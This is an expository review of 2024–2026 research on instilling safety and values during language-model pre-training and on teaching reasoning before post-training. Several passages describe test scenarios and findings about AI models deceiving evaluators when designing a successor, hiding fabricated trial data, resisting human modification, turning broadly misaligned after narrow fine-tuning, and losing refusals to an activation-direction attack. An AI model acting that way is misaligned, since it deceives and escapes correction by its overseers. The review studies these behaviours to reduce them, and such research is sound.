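3. Text rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely refuses and explains why. The language model then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.

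They also inserted a harm tag at random places in unsafe text, at about 5 per cent of positions, and never in safe text. Korbak and colleagues' markers control what kind of sentence the model writes next. The harm tag works more like a detector, because a model that gives the tag a high probability has in effect classified the preceding text as unsafe. At each step, a generation method called SafeBeam produces several possible continuations, discards the half after which the tag is most probable, and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

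Before any post-training, the standard model completed 44 per cent of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model 11 per cent. After the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals, nearly all the models refused nearly all harmful prompts. The difference returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. The table gives the rates after this step.

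| Pre-training data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With harm tags and SafeBeam added as well | about 8% |

Removing all harmful text from the training data made the model less safe than leaving it in, which is evidence against relying on filtering alone. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again found that training only on safe text gave the least safe base model in a follow-up on timing, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* The average score on nine standard benchmarks hardly changed, from 42.8 per cent with raw text to 42.9 per cent with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The effect on harmless requests that sound dangerous is less clear, because Maini and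 colleagues report a modest increase in unnecessary refusals in one place and no drawback in another.

They conclude that safety has to be "built in". The results do show that pre-training can make safe behaviour more durable, since models that looked equally safe after instruction training differed greatly after a little further training on mathematics. But most of the comparisons are between models that saw the extra material and models that never did, so they measure the effect of the material itself rather than the effect of introducing it during pre-training instead of later.

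The exception is the harm tag. After the mathematics training, the model fulfilled about 30 per cent of harmful requests when Maini and colleagues had introduced the tag only during instruction training, against 8 per cent when they had used it from pre-training onwards. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the tag's timing, because the second model apparently also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which together had already lowered the rate to 20 per cent.

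Maini and colleagues report a larger reduction from the refusals (8.5 points) than from moral education (5.1 points), yet they credit moral education with the largest gain and suggest that it moves the model from following rules to reasoning. The moral education articles also gave the model more text about harmful requests, so their explanations may not have caused the reduction.

### From labels to judges

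In newer work, the model writes its own continuations during pre-training instead of only learning from existing text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) give a 1.4-billion-parameter model the start of a document and have it write the next 128 tokens. A stronger, post-trained model judges these attempts, sometimes alongside the original text or a safer rewrite, and training favours the best version. When they continued an existing model's pre-training this way, its average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1.

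When models were trained from scratch, the method scored 97.5, compared with 85.2 for ordinary training. Training them only to predict the safer rewrites, without any judging, gave 96.7, so almost all of the gain came from the better text. Judging improved the quality of the writing much more than it improved this score.

A model can be safe without being useful. One of their failed variants, which trained on its own attempts with no judge, produced perfectly safe output because it had collapsed into writing strings of meaningless words and symbols.

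All the safety and preference scores in these experiments measure properties of text, such as whether it is rude, reveals an address or complies with a harmful request, so they are weak evidence about a model's goals. For example, when the agent finds fabricated readings in a clinical trial and leaves them out of its report, each of Korbak and colleagues' scorers would still mark the report as good, because it is polite, contains no phone numbers and follows the style guide. To train for honesty in this way, a developer would need a scorer that compares the report with the hospital's records, because a sentence like "We found no irregularities" can be true or a lie depending on the trial.

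The experiments also provide almost no evidence about reasoning. The SafeLM models solved fewer than 8 per cent of school mathematics problems before their extra training, and the safety tests measured whether a model complied without requiring it to reason through several steps. No one tested whether changing a model's stated reasons for refusing would make it comply.

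## Early and late value training compared

Two teams varied the timing of value training in 2026 and came to different conclusions. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AIs still work when developers add them at the very end of base-model training. Minder and colleagues, who tested a version of model raising, concluded that training should include values from the first token. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, partly because the two studies used "late" to mean different things.

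### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the corpus. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved well for one model's training set and badly for the other's.

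In a typical test question, the model is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the current model's goals and hide this from evaluators. For each of 2,671 such questions, the team generated about 2,800 documents on average in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

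| What the base model read | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples thus worked much better than removing bad ones. The model also learned more from the good documents than the answers to particular questions, since it improved just as much on the textbook questions. But both sets of questions cover similar dangers and offer the same kind of choice, and more general examples of good AI behaviour helped far less than the targeted documents. These examples were some 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include admirable AIs, such as a cheerful and steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. The stories may have contained too much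 plot and scenery, or a model of this size may be unable to apply lessons from fiction to questions such as how to design its successor.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With an instruction describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, the filtered model 28 per cent, and the model with good documents 9 per cent. Surprisingly, the model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AIs chose it much less often than the ordinary model, at 21 per cent. This resembles the result with 4chan text, where more exposure to toxicity in pre-training made toxicity easier to suppress in later training.

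The gap between 34 and 9 per cent doesn't show that pre-training is a better place than post-training to teach these values, because the comparison was between relevant documents and largely irrelevant fine-tuning. The safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and hardly at all with AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. Models from other developers can also evidently reach a similar score without these documents. Without any instruction about being helpful or honest, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 13 per cent of the time. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, which weren't trained on them, did so 17 and 15 per cent of the time.

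### Moving the documents later

To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained two more models on the good documents, one only during mid-training and the other during a final stage after mid-training. This final stage made up about 1 per cent of base-model training. The rates below are for the questions with matching documents.

| When the model read the good documents | Tokens of good documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the "helpful, honest and harmless" instruction |
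|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Short final stage | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

In the base models, later documents had a larger effect, as expected if recent text counts for more. Post-training then reversed much of this effect. The misaligned rate rose by 14 points in the model with the short final stage but by only 4 in the model that had read the documents throughout. The effect of early documents therefore lasted better, as advocates of early training predict. But the model that read documents throughout also read eleven times as many, so its advantage may have come from the quantity.

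After post-training, the difference between 13.2 and 15.2 per cent is too small to support a conclusion. Each figure comes from a single training run, and changing the wording of the prompt shifted the rates by a similar amount. When the team repeated the experiment with the filtered corpus, the order reversed, and the rate was 15.6 per cent with documents throughout training and 11.9 per cent with the short final stage.

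The difference between mid-training and the final stage is more surprising. Both came late and used the same 500 million tokens of documents, yet the rate after post-training was 24.2 per cent when the documents were added in mid-training and 15.2 per cent when they were added in the final stage. The documents made up about 1 per cent of the text in mid-training and half of it in the final stage. The size of the parameter updates, which had fallen to zero by the end of mid-training, also rose again in the final stage to three-quarters of its original peak. Training on the documents in a short, concentrated period may work better than spreading them thinly through other text. If so, concentration matters at least as much as timing.

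The strangest effect of timing involved documents about badly behaved AIs. When these were spread throughout training, the post-trained model chose misaligned actions 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the model trained without them. Adding the same kind of document in mid-training or the final stage raised the rate to about 45 per cent. Tice and colleagues acknowledge they can't clearly explain these patterns.

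They favour late insertion mostly for practical reasons. A developer can add the documents to an existing base model and try again if they don't work. Late insertion also reduced capability slightly less than including the documents throughout training. The average score on seven benchmarks was 49 per cent for the ordinary model, 47 per cent with late documents and 45 per cent with documents throughout.

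### First-person reflections

Minder and colleagues wanted the model to learn an assistant's values by writing as that assistant, long before it had any conversations. They selected about a tenth of their pre-training documents. A language model read each one up to a random point and then wrote a short first-person reflection, guided by a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the prevention of harm. The reflections often cite these articles by number. They appear in 51 million documents but average 53 tokens, so they make up only 0.55 per cent of the training text.

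A special marker comes before each reflection and later opens the assistant's turns in chat. The model should therefore learn to associate the marker with one consistent speaker, while still learning to imitate everyone else in the corpus.

The main comparison is between two versions of the model. The early version trains on documents with reflections throughout pre-training. The mid-training version first trains on the same documents without reflections, then is given them again in mid-training with the reflections added. On this second pass, only the reflections count towards the loss, so both versions learn from the same tokens over the whole of training. This controls for content much better than Tice and colleagues did. The control is still imperfect because the early version learned from most of the reflections while parameter updates were at full size, whereas the mid-training version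 learned from them as the updates shrank to zero.

Every version then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations. The model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers in these conversations, using the same constitution.

One test uses a published set of moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the fine-tuning targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. The agent that finds copied blood-pressure readings is in a similar position, but in the dilemma the model only has to pick one of two described actions.

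Among the larger models, which had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, the early version chose risky actions in these dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model and 19 points less often than the mid-training version. It also answered 66.7 per cent of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of the constitution, compared with 55.2 per cent for the ordinary model. Mid-training had very little effect on either test. When the researchers ranked the values implied by the models' choices, truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the early version, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the mid-training and ordinary models.

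The mid-training version resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one, and both did better than the ordinary model. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing honestly in a dilemma, and the two apparently don't need the same training.

In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the early version led mid-training by only about 4 points on the dilemmas, and all versions ranked the values similarly. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of starting early grows with scale. If true, this would be important because the best current models are vastly larger. But the conclusion is based on only two model sizes, and the training data changed along with model size. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

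Early training did not help in one type of dilemma, which tested whether an AI would resist human attempts to modify it. The ordinary model made the fewest bad choices in these dilemmas. A model with firmer values might be less willing to let people change them, which would be a serious drawback if those values turned out to be wrong. The experiment can't show whether this is the reason.

### Persona binding

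Most of the benefit of early reflections appeared only after fine-tuning. At the end of pre-training, the early and ordinary 3-billion-parameter models scored 52.1 and 49.3 per cent on the constitution test, which could easily be a chance difference. They were 2.8 points apart on the dilemmas. Fine-tuning widened these gaps to 11.5 and 18.2 points. Minder and colleagues explain this as persona binding, in which pre-training teaches the model a persona and post-training must attach the assistant to it.

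They tested this by keeping the prompts in the fine-tuning set but replacing the matched answers with the ones from the original datasets. Let $M$ be the rate of risky choices after fine-tuning. The extra benefit that matched answers bring to a model with early reflections is

$$\big[M_{\text{early}}(\text{original}) - M_{\text{early}}(\text{matched})\big] - \big[M_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{original}) - M_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{matched})\big]$$

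On the dilemmas, the result was clearly positive. It would have been zero if matched answers were simply better training data, because both models would have gained equally. The values from the reflections also showed up only when the answers matched. Binding mattered much less on the constitution test. Using the same marker in chat as in pre-training made little difference, so what the assistant says in fine-tuning seems to matter more than the marker.

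The same language model wrote the reflections and the matched answers, so they share a style as well as a set of values. It is unclear whether the style, the values or both have to match. Testing answers written by a different model to express the same constitution would help separate the two.

Another experiment tested whether particular ideas from pre-training carried over into the finished assistant. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited the article, then gave the models prompts that would normally lead them to cite it. On average, the early model still cited the article at 21 per cent of its usual rate. The ordinary model never cited it, because nothing in its training mentioned the article.

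The assistant had therefore picked up something it could only have learned in pre-training. However, nearly four-fifths of the citations disappeared when fine-tuning no longer supported them. Citing an article on honesty also does not show that a model is honest.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies got similar results where their comparisons were most alike. After post-training, models trained on the material throughout did better than models trained on it only in mid-training, by 11 points in Tice and colleagues' experiment and 19 in Minder and colleagues'. The disagreement comes from Tice and colleagues' short final stage, which did nearly as well as using documents throughout. Minder and colleagues didn't include such a stage. Nobody has yet tried putting the first-person reflections into a similarly brief, concentrated stage, which would do a lot to settle the matter.

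Scale doesn't explain the disagreement. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were more than twice the size of the largest models trained on reflections, and had slightly more training data. If early training always improved relative to late training as models grew, it should have had a clearer advantage in these larger models.

The two kinds of text also teach different things. Documents about AIs describe what some AI did, in the third person, while reflections let the model practise being the assistant. When Minder and colleagues rewrote the reflections in the third person for the smaller models, performance on the constitution test fell almost to the level of the ordinary model, so the voice can matter. But they changed the voice only in the early version, so the result doesn't show that first-person text depends more on timing than third-person text does. Third-person documents also worked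 very well for Tice and colleagues.

The difference between the tests probably explains more. The documents about AIs describe situations much like those in the test questions, and a model can learn late in training that an AI in such a situation makes the safe choice. The moral dilemmas require a model to apply general principles to situations that its training didn't target. This plausibly takes longer exposure across many subjects, though neither study tested the idea directly.

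Post-training also differed. Ordinary post-training shrank the effect of the documents, which was largest in the base model, while matched post-training increased the effect of the reflections, which was tiny in the base model. One reason may be that the documents are about AIs in general, and the base-model test told the model that it was an AI. The reflections belong to a speaker with its own marker, and the plain-text questions given to the base models may not have evoked that speaker. An early start might therefore help mainly when the developer plans the later stages around it. In that case, the benefit would depend on both early and late training, and it would make little sense to ask which matters most.

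Sam and colleagues introduced safety material at different points in pre-training and found that the best starting point depended on how the finished model generated text. With a standard method, which picks each token from a few of the most probable ones, the models were most robust when the material started after 20 or 60 per cent of training. With SafeBeam, which uses harm tags to reject unsafe continuations, starting at the beginning was best.

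Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from training on general, safe text before any special safety material. This fits the point that a model needs some idea of honesty before it can learn to prefer it. But their tests cover harmful requests and jailbreaks, where Minder and colleagues also found no need to start safety training at the first token.

### What survives further training

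Instilling values early would be worthwhile if they lasted longer than values added in fine-tuning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to record. Further training changes how well the model compresses its earlier datasets, with smaller changes for larger datasets. Pre-training datasets are far larger than alignment datasets, so the model tends to keep patterns from pre-training and forget those from alignment. The paper calls this elasticity and finds that it increases with model size and the amount of pre-training data.

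The theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the experiments did not cover the full course of pre-training and alignment. The theory also supports early training less than it may seem to. If a disturbed model moves back towards its pre-training data, it moves back towards all of that data, and more than 99 per cent of the tokens in the corpus with reflections come from other speakers.

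Tice and colleagues found no elasticity when they fine-tuned their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. If the models had been reverting, the ordinary model's rate of misaligned choices should have risen from about 35 per cent towards its base model's 45 per cent. Instead, the models generally stayed where post-training had left them. This is as encouraging for post-training as for pre-training. However, the test was fairly mild because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions.

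With reflections, the results depended on the measure. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. All versions got worse on the dilemmas and the constitution test, but the early ones still scored higher. Refusals weakened much more. The share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data returned that share to about 2 per cent and largely restored the other scores. A developer who controls later training therefore has an easy remedy, whether the values were instilled early or late.

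The same split appeared under an attack on the models' internals. Researchers can often stop a model from refusing by finding a direction in its internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then removing it. This attack broke the refusals of every version, with the largest drop in those trained on reflections. Yet the early versions still made better choices than the others in the dilemmas, so what they learned about values from the reflections did not depend entirely on the refusal mechanism.

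A smaller study found much less durable effects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals because ordinary safety training includes little about it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a finished chat model, on about 2,500 documents that link good outcomes to concern for animal welfare, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 open-ended questions, the copy trained on documents scored 77 per cent and the other scored 40 per cent.

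Both copies then received ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48 and 42 per cent. After 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, and the advantage of the documents had gone.

Both copies learned about compassion after the model was otherwise complete, so the experiment compares two formats rather than two stages of training. The comparison of formats is also uneven, because training on the documents covered 27 times as many tokens about compassion. The scores may also be biased, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. In a separate test, documents by Grok or Claude led to scores 8 to 9 points lower than documents by Gemini. Gemini may have written better documents or given higher scores to answers that sounded like its own.

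The values that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained into their model faded, while those in Tice and colleagues' study lasted, and the amount of text seems the likelier reason. Even the smallest set of documents about AIs that Tice and colleagues used had about a hundred times as many tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest instead that the results differed because they had started from a model that was already a chatbot. But in another of their experiments they started from a base model, and instruction training still greatly reduced its compassion.

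Early value training did not reliably protect models from emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model malicious in general, as in the insecure-code experiment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pre-training mixtures consistently reduced the problem. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model whose pre-training included a billion tokens about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

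This failure is significant because early training is meant to prevent something close to it. If pre-training had firmly fixed a good persona, a small set of bad financial tips should not dislodge it. The documents changed the model's default behavior, but other personas remained easy to elicit. Minder and colleagues don't report this test for their reflections, which aim more directly at giving the assistant a single character.

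### Choosing a letter

Both main studies measured values by having a model choose between fixed options, with no reasoning beforehand. Tice and colleagues told their base models to answer with a single letter. The options were also easy to tell apart. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time as a helpful, honest assistant, and 99 per cent when asked to answer as a misaligned AI would. This also shows that a model can identify the good option without being disposed to choose it when something is at stake.

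The models trained on reflections couldn't answer the constitution test reliably even in this simple form. They picked whichever option came first about 95 per cent of the time, regardless of what it said. Minder and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities the model gave to the four letters. They presented each question four times, so that every option appeared once in every position, and gave option $o$ the score

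$$s(o) = \sum_{r=0}^{3} \ell_r(o)$$

where $\ell_r(o)$ is the log-probability of the letter that stands for $o$ in arrangement $r$. The bias towards the first position affects every option once, so it cancels out, and the highest score counts as the model's choice. For the dilemmas they also used probabilities and shuffled the order. This is a sensible way to detect a preference in a small model. But a preference that appears only after averaging over several arrangements may be too weak to decide what the model does in any one of them. The researchers used probabilities partly because the models often hedged or refused when they could answer freely.

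During pre-training, the reflections could not guide the text that followed them, even though they look like reasoning. Minder and colleagues blocked the rest of each document from drawing on the reflection, so that the model would continue the text as if the reflection were not there. This avoids teaching the model that a swindler's letter can continue unchanged after an ethical reflection. Pre-training therefore taught the model to write reflections but not to use them. Fine-tuning may have taught it to use them, because the assistant's answers also contain reflections, but the tests would not have detected this.

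Neither study included the reinforcement learning (RL) that turns a model into a modern reasoning model. Tice and colleagues stopped at preference optimisation. Minder and colleagues stopped at supervised fine-tuning, and they list the effect of RL on persona binding as an open problem. The gains from Anthropic's documents lasted through RL, but the differences in OpenAI's experiment mostly disappeared in realistic tests.

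Both teams have released their models, so other researchers could start the missing test. They could let the early version write a reflection on the fabricated drug trial before it chooses, replace that reflection with one that favours keeping quiet, and measure how much the probability of reporting the fabrication falls.

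## Teaching reasoning during pre-training

Minder and colleagues put first-person reflections into a pre-training corpus but prevented the model from using them to predict the text that followed. Researchers who want models to get better at mathematics and science instead put thoughts before a text so that the model can use them to predict it. They usually do this by continuing to pre-train an existing base model. Some train the model to imitate another model's thoughts, while others have it write its own and reward those that help it predict the text.

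### Imitating reconstructed thoughts

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, treat a proof or a legal opinion as the result of thinking that its author left out. They had Gemma2-9B-it, a Google chat model, reconstruct this thinking for 150,000 short texts about mathematics and science and another 150,000 from US court cases. They put the reconstructed thinking before each text and trained the base model, Gemma2-9B, on the thinking and the text with the ordinary next-token loss. They call this method Reasoning CPT (continual pre-training).

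In one example, a court explains why it will redact part of a decision. The inserted thought recalls a protective order, rejects a first argument as too generic, and then concludes with an "Aha!" that the real reason is that publication would help two companies' competitors. The court then gives the same reason. The annotator had already read the court's text, so the thought reveals the conclusion in advance.

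The baseline is continued pre-training on the same texts without the thoughts. The evaluation uses MMLU questions, which GPT-4o sorted by difficulty.

| Training | All questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 65.8% | 41.3% |
| Science texts | 67.3% | 43.9% |
| Science texts with thoughts | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| Law texts | 66.7% | 44.6% |
| Law texts with thoughts | 68.1% | 52.5% |

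The thoughts added about 8 points on the hardest questions and less than 2 overall. Thoughts about law also improved the score on science questions, which suggests that the model learned more than facts. The thoughts more than doubled the amount of training text, but Reasoning CPT still did better when Ishibashi and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens. That comparison doesn't count the compute used to generate the thoughts.

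Part of the gain may come from the format of the test. Every model's prompt included two worked examples with thoughts between special tags, but only the Reasoning CPT models had been trained on those tags. The annotator was also a post-trained model, so the base model may have picked up some effects of post-training before its own post-training. Ishibashi and colleagues left testing whether the gains survive further training to future work.

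Ruan and colleagues used stronger baselines. Their model that scored 25 per cent on MATH trained on only 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated with the added thoughts up to a budget of 8 billion training tokens. This budget doesn't include GPT-4o-mini's work on the thoughts. A model that spent the whole budget on fresh pages scored 11 per cent, and one trained on the original pages rewritten to include reasoning steps scored 19 per cent. When Ruan and colleagues made their model reason in ordinary text instead of between the markers used in training, its score fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore remained without the markers, though this doesn't show how the model would have scored without reasoning.

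They also tried to do without the stronger annotator. After initial training on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, their model wrote four candidate thoughts for each piece of text, and the weighting described earlier selected one. They then retrained the original base model on the selected thoughts and repeated the process. Scores on MATH improved for three rounds, and for four when they fine-tuned each model before testing it. The models also kept their advantage over models trained on plain text after this fine-tuning. The later gains can't come simply from another model's post-training, because by then the model was learning from its own thoughts.

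### Thinking mid-training

Tan and colleagues followed imitation with a stage that rewards the results of a thought. Their method, thinking mid-training, has three steps:

1. An open reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, inserts thoughts into web pages and mathematical text.
2. Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, trains on half of the annotated corpus with the ordinary loss.
3. For the other half, it reads the start of a passage, writes its own thoughts and then writes its own continuation. The annotator now acts as a judge, and gives a reward of 1 if the continuation matches the original well enough and 0 if it doesn't.

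In the third step, training reinforces a thought only if its continuations match the original more often than those of other thoughts. As training went on, the model's reward rose and its thoughts grew longer.

Before any post-training, Llama-3-8B averaged 5 per cent on five reasoning benchmarks. Its average rose to 10 per cent after 10.5 billion tokens of plain text, 22 per cent after the same number of tokens of annotated text, and 34 per cent when RL followed the annotated text. The comparison between plain and annotated text controls for the number of training tokens, but not for the help of an annotator fifteen times the size of Llama-3-8B. The starting score is also suspiciously low. The base model solved only 1 per cent of the simple word problems in GSM8K, probably because it often failed to give its answer in a form that the test could score.

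The method helped Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model from Alibaba, much less. Its average over the same five tests fell from 59.0 per cent before the extra training to 42.9 per cent after it was trained to imitate the annotator's thoughts, which was lower than after training on plain text. RL then raised the average to 59.5 per cent, only 0.5 percentage points above where it started. The large gains for Llama may therefore depend on the model having seen little explicit reasoning before.

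### RLP and the information-gain reward

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward thoughts without a judge. RLP stands for Reinforcement Learning Pre-training, and it needs only ordinary text. In their experiments it worked as follows:

1. Pick one position at random in a document.
2. Have the model read everything before that position and write 16 different thoughts.
3. For each thought, measure the probability that the model gives to the actual next token after reading both the text and the thought.
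4. Measure the probability of the same token without a thought. A second copy of the model does this, with parameters that are a slowly moving average of the first copy's.
5. Reward each thought by the difference between the two log-probabilities, and make the thoughts with above-average rewards more likely.

With $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, $x_t$ for the next token and $c$ for the thought, the reward is

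$$r(c) = \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar{P}$ belongs to the copy that sees no thought. Take Westerberg's passage about a 23 per cent reduction in symptoms, which continues with "However". Suppose the model gives this word a probability of 0.20 without a thought, and 0.50 after a thought which suspects that the result is less impressive than it looks. The thought earns ln 0.50 − ln 0.20 = ln 2.5, or about 0.92 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A thought that lowers the probability to 0.10 earns −0.69.

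The model generates each thought before it receives the next token, so any gain must come from computing something it could not compute in a single step.

Training then compares the $G = 16$ thoughts with each other. Thought $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(r(c_i) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that thought more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The update applies only to the thought, with no loss on $x_t$ itself. RLP therefore trains the model to write thoughts that help it as it currently reads them, and doesn't directly train it to make better use of a given thought.

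The no-thought probability is the same for all 16 thoughts, so it cancels when training subtracts the average. Suppose the model had given "However" a probability of 0.60 without thinking. Thoughts that lead to 0.50 and 0.10 would both be harmful, with rewards of −0.18 and −1.79, but the gap between them would still be 1.61 and the update would be the same. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend reinforcing the least harmful thought, since it does raise the average reward. But the method only picks the best of the thoughts the model happens to write, and never teaches it that a particular word needs no thought.

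*RLP* reports large gains. In the comparison that best controls for compute, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4 per cent on mathematics and science tests. The same model averaged 38.0 per cent after ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, 35 times as many, to roughly match the extra compute RLP uses to write the thoughts. RLP also worked when the training data was general web pages, raising the average from the base model's 34.2 per cent to 42.1.

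The evidence for starting much earlier is harder to interpret. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model that was a fifth of the way through pre-training, and its average score doubled from 12 to 24 per cent. But before RLP the model scored 12 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and learning to give one would raise its scores even if its reasoning did not improve.

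*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticises rewards of this kind because ordinary text can continue in many valid ways. A sensible thought might lead the model to expect "Nevertheless", and RLP would penalise that thought if the author wrote "However" instead.

### What remains after post-training

Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave their models the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then RL on mathematics problems. Tan and colleagues used only RL. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the average score, before and after post-training.

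| What the developers added | Compared with | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Ordinary training on the same text | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, 12-billion-parameter model | Ordinary training to 20 trillion tokens | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Annotated text, Llama-3-8B | Plain text | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| RL after annotated text, Llama-3-8B | Annotated text alone | 11.7 | 3.6 |

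Early RL thus lost at least half its lead, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe its gains as compounding with post-training. For the 12-billion-parameter model, RLP fell behind ordinary training on one of the two science averages, at 64.8 per cent against 66.9. The obvious explanation is that later training gives every model similar practice, so the models without early RL catch up.

The lead from annotated text grew instead. Post-training here had no supervised stage, so the model trained on plain text never imitated explicit reasoning. Testing the effect of timing would require training that model on the same annotated text later. The *Thinking Mid-training* page advertises a 3.2-fold improvement for the full method over post-training alone, with no mid-training. The improvement over the model mid-trained on plain text is 2.3-fold.

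Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to rewarding thoughts on ordinary text in a controlled comparison, *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* They used 421,000 short human solutions to competition problems, which give the derivation but not the thinking behind it, and 152,000 long reasoning traces from a strong model. They compared two methods related to RLP with plain supervised fine-tuning on a mix of the solutions and traces. One method rewards a model for naming the next token correctly after a thought, and the other for predicting the next sentence. Every model then had the same final RL.

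After the final RL, the mixed model averaged 67.4 per cent on six sets of competition mathematics, compared with 64.2 for next-token rewards and 63.6 for next-sentence rewards. A model trained only on the long traces averaged 59.0, so the human solutions did help the models trained with the reward methods. But those methods took more than 60 times as many GPU-hours as the simpler mixed training. Before the final RL, the mixed model was the worst by about 20 points across all the tests, so a developer relying on scores at that point would have chosen the wrong method.

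Tang and colleagues also ran the reward methods on the mixed model before its final RL, to check whether the methods had simply covered too little text. This gave no improvement. They didn't test RLP, which uses a graded reward and random positions and beat the same next-token method in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' own experiments. But the published baselines for RLP don't include a mixture like Tang and colleagues', so it is unclear how much of RLP's advantage would remain against one.

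### Does RL create reasoning or draw it out?

How much reasoning to teach before post-training depends partly on what RL can add later. When DeepSeek introduced its R1 reasoning model in 2025, it described reflection, in which a model re-examines its own work, as emerging through RL. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested for reflection during pre-training. The test planted small errors in worked solutions so that they led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and had 40 partly trained versions of OLMo 2 continue the text. One 7-billion-parameter version, which had seen 198 billion of its 4 trillion training tokens, pointed out an omission by writing "we forgot the cow!"

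Nearly every version recovered from a planted error at least once on each of six tasks. One recovery is weak evidence, because some tasks had thousands of problems. The better evidence is that accuracy rose with pre-training compute. Its correlation with the logarithm of compute averaged 0.76. Models were worse at correcting their own mistakes than planted ones. On GSM8K, they pointed out their own mistakes more often as pre-training went on, but successful correction was only weakly related to compute.

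The scoring counts every right answer as reflection, even when the model recovers without mentioning the error, which is a failure of faithfulness. On GSM8K, recoveries in which the model pointed out the error became more common with compute (a correlation of 0.86), but silent recoveries did not (0.01). Ordinary pre-training therefore seems to make models more likely to state such corrections, at least after a prompt like "Wait,". They rarely do so unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6 per cent of a pre-trained model's attempts at mathematics problems.

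RL can reinforce a behaviour that appears once in 170 attempts. Researchers disagree about whether it can also add abilities that the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that RL makes a model more likely to succeed in its first few attempts, but that the base model solves just as many problems if it gets enough tries. Others report that, after long RL runs, models can solve problems that the base model never solved.

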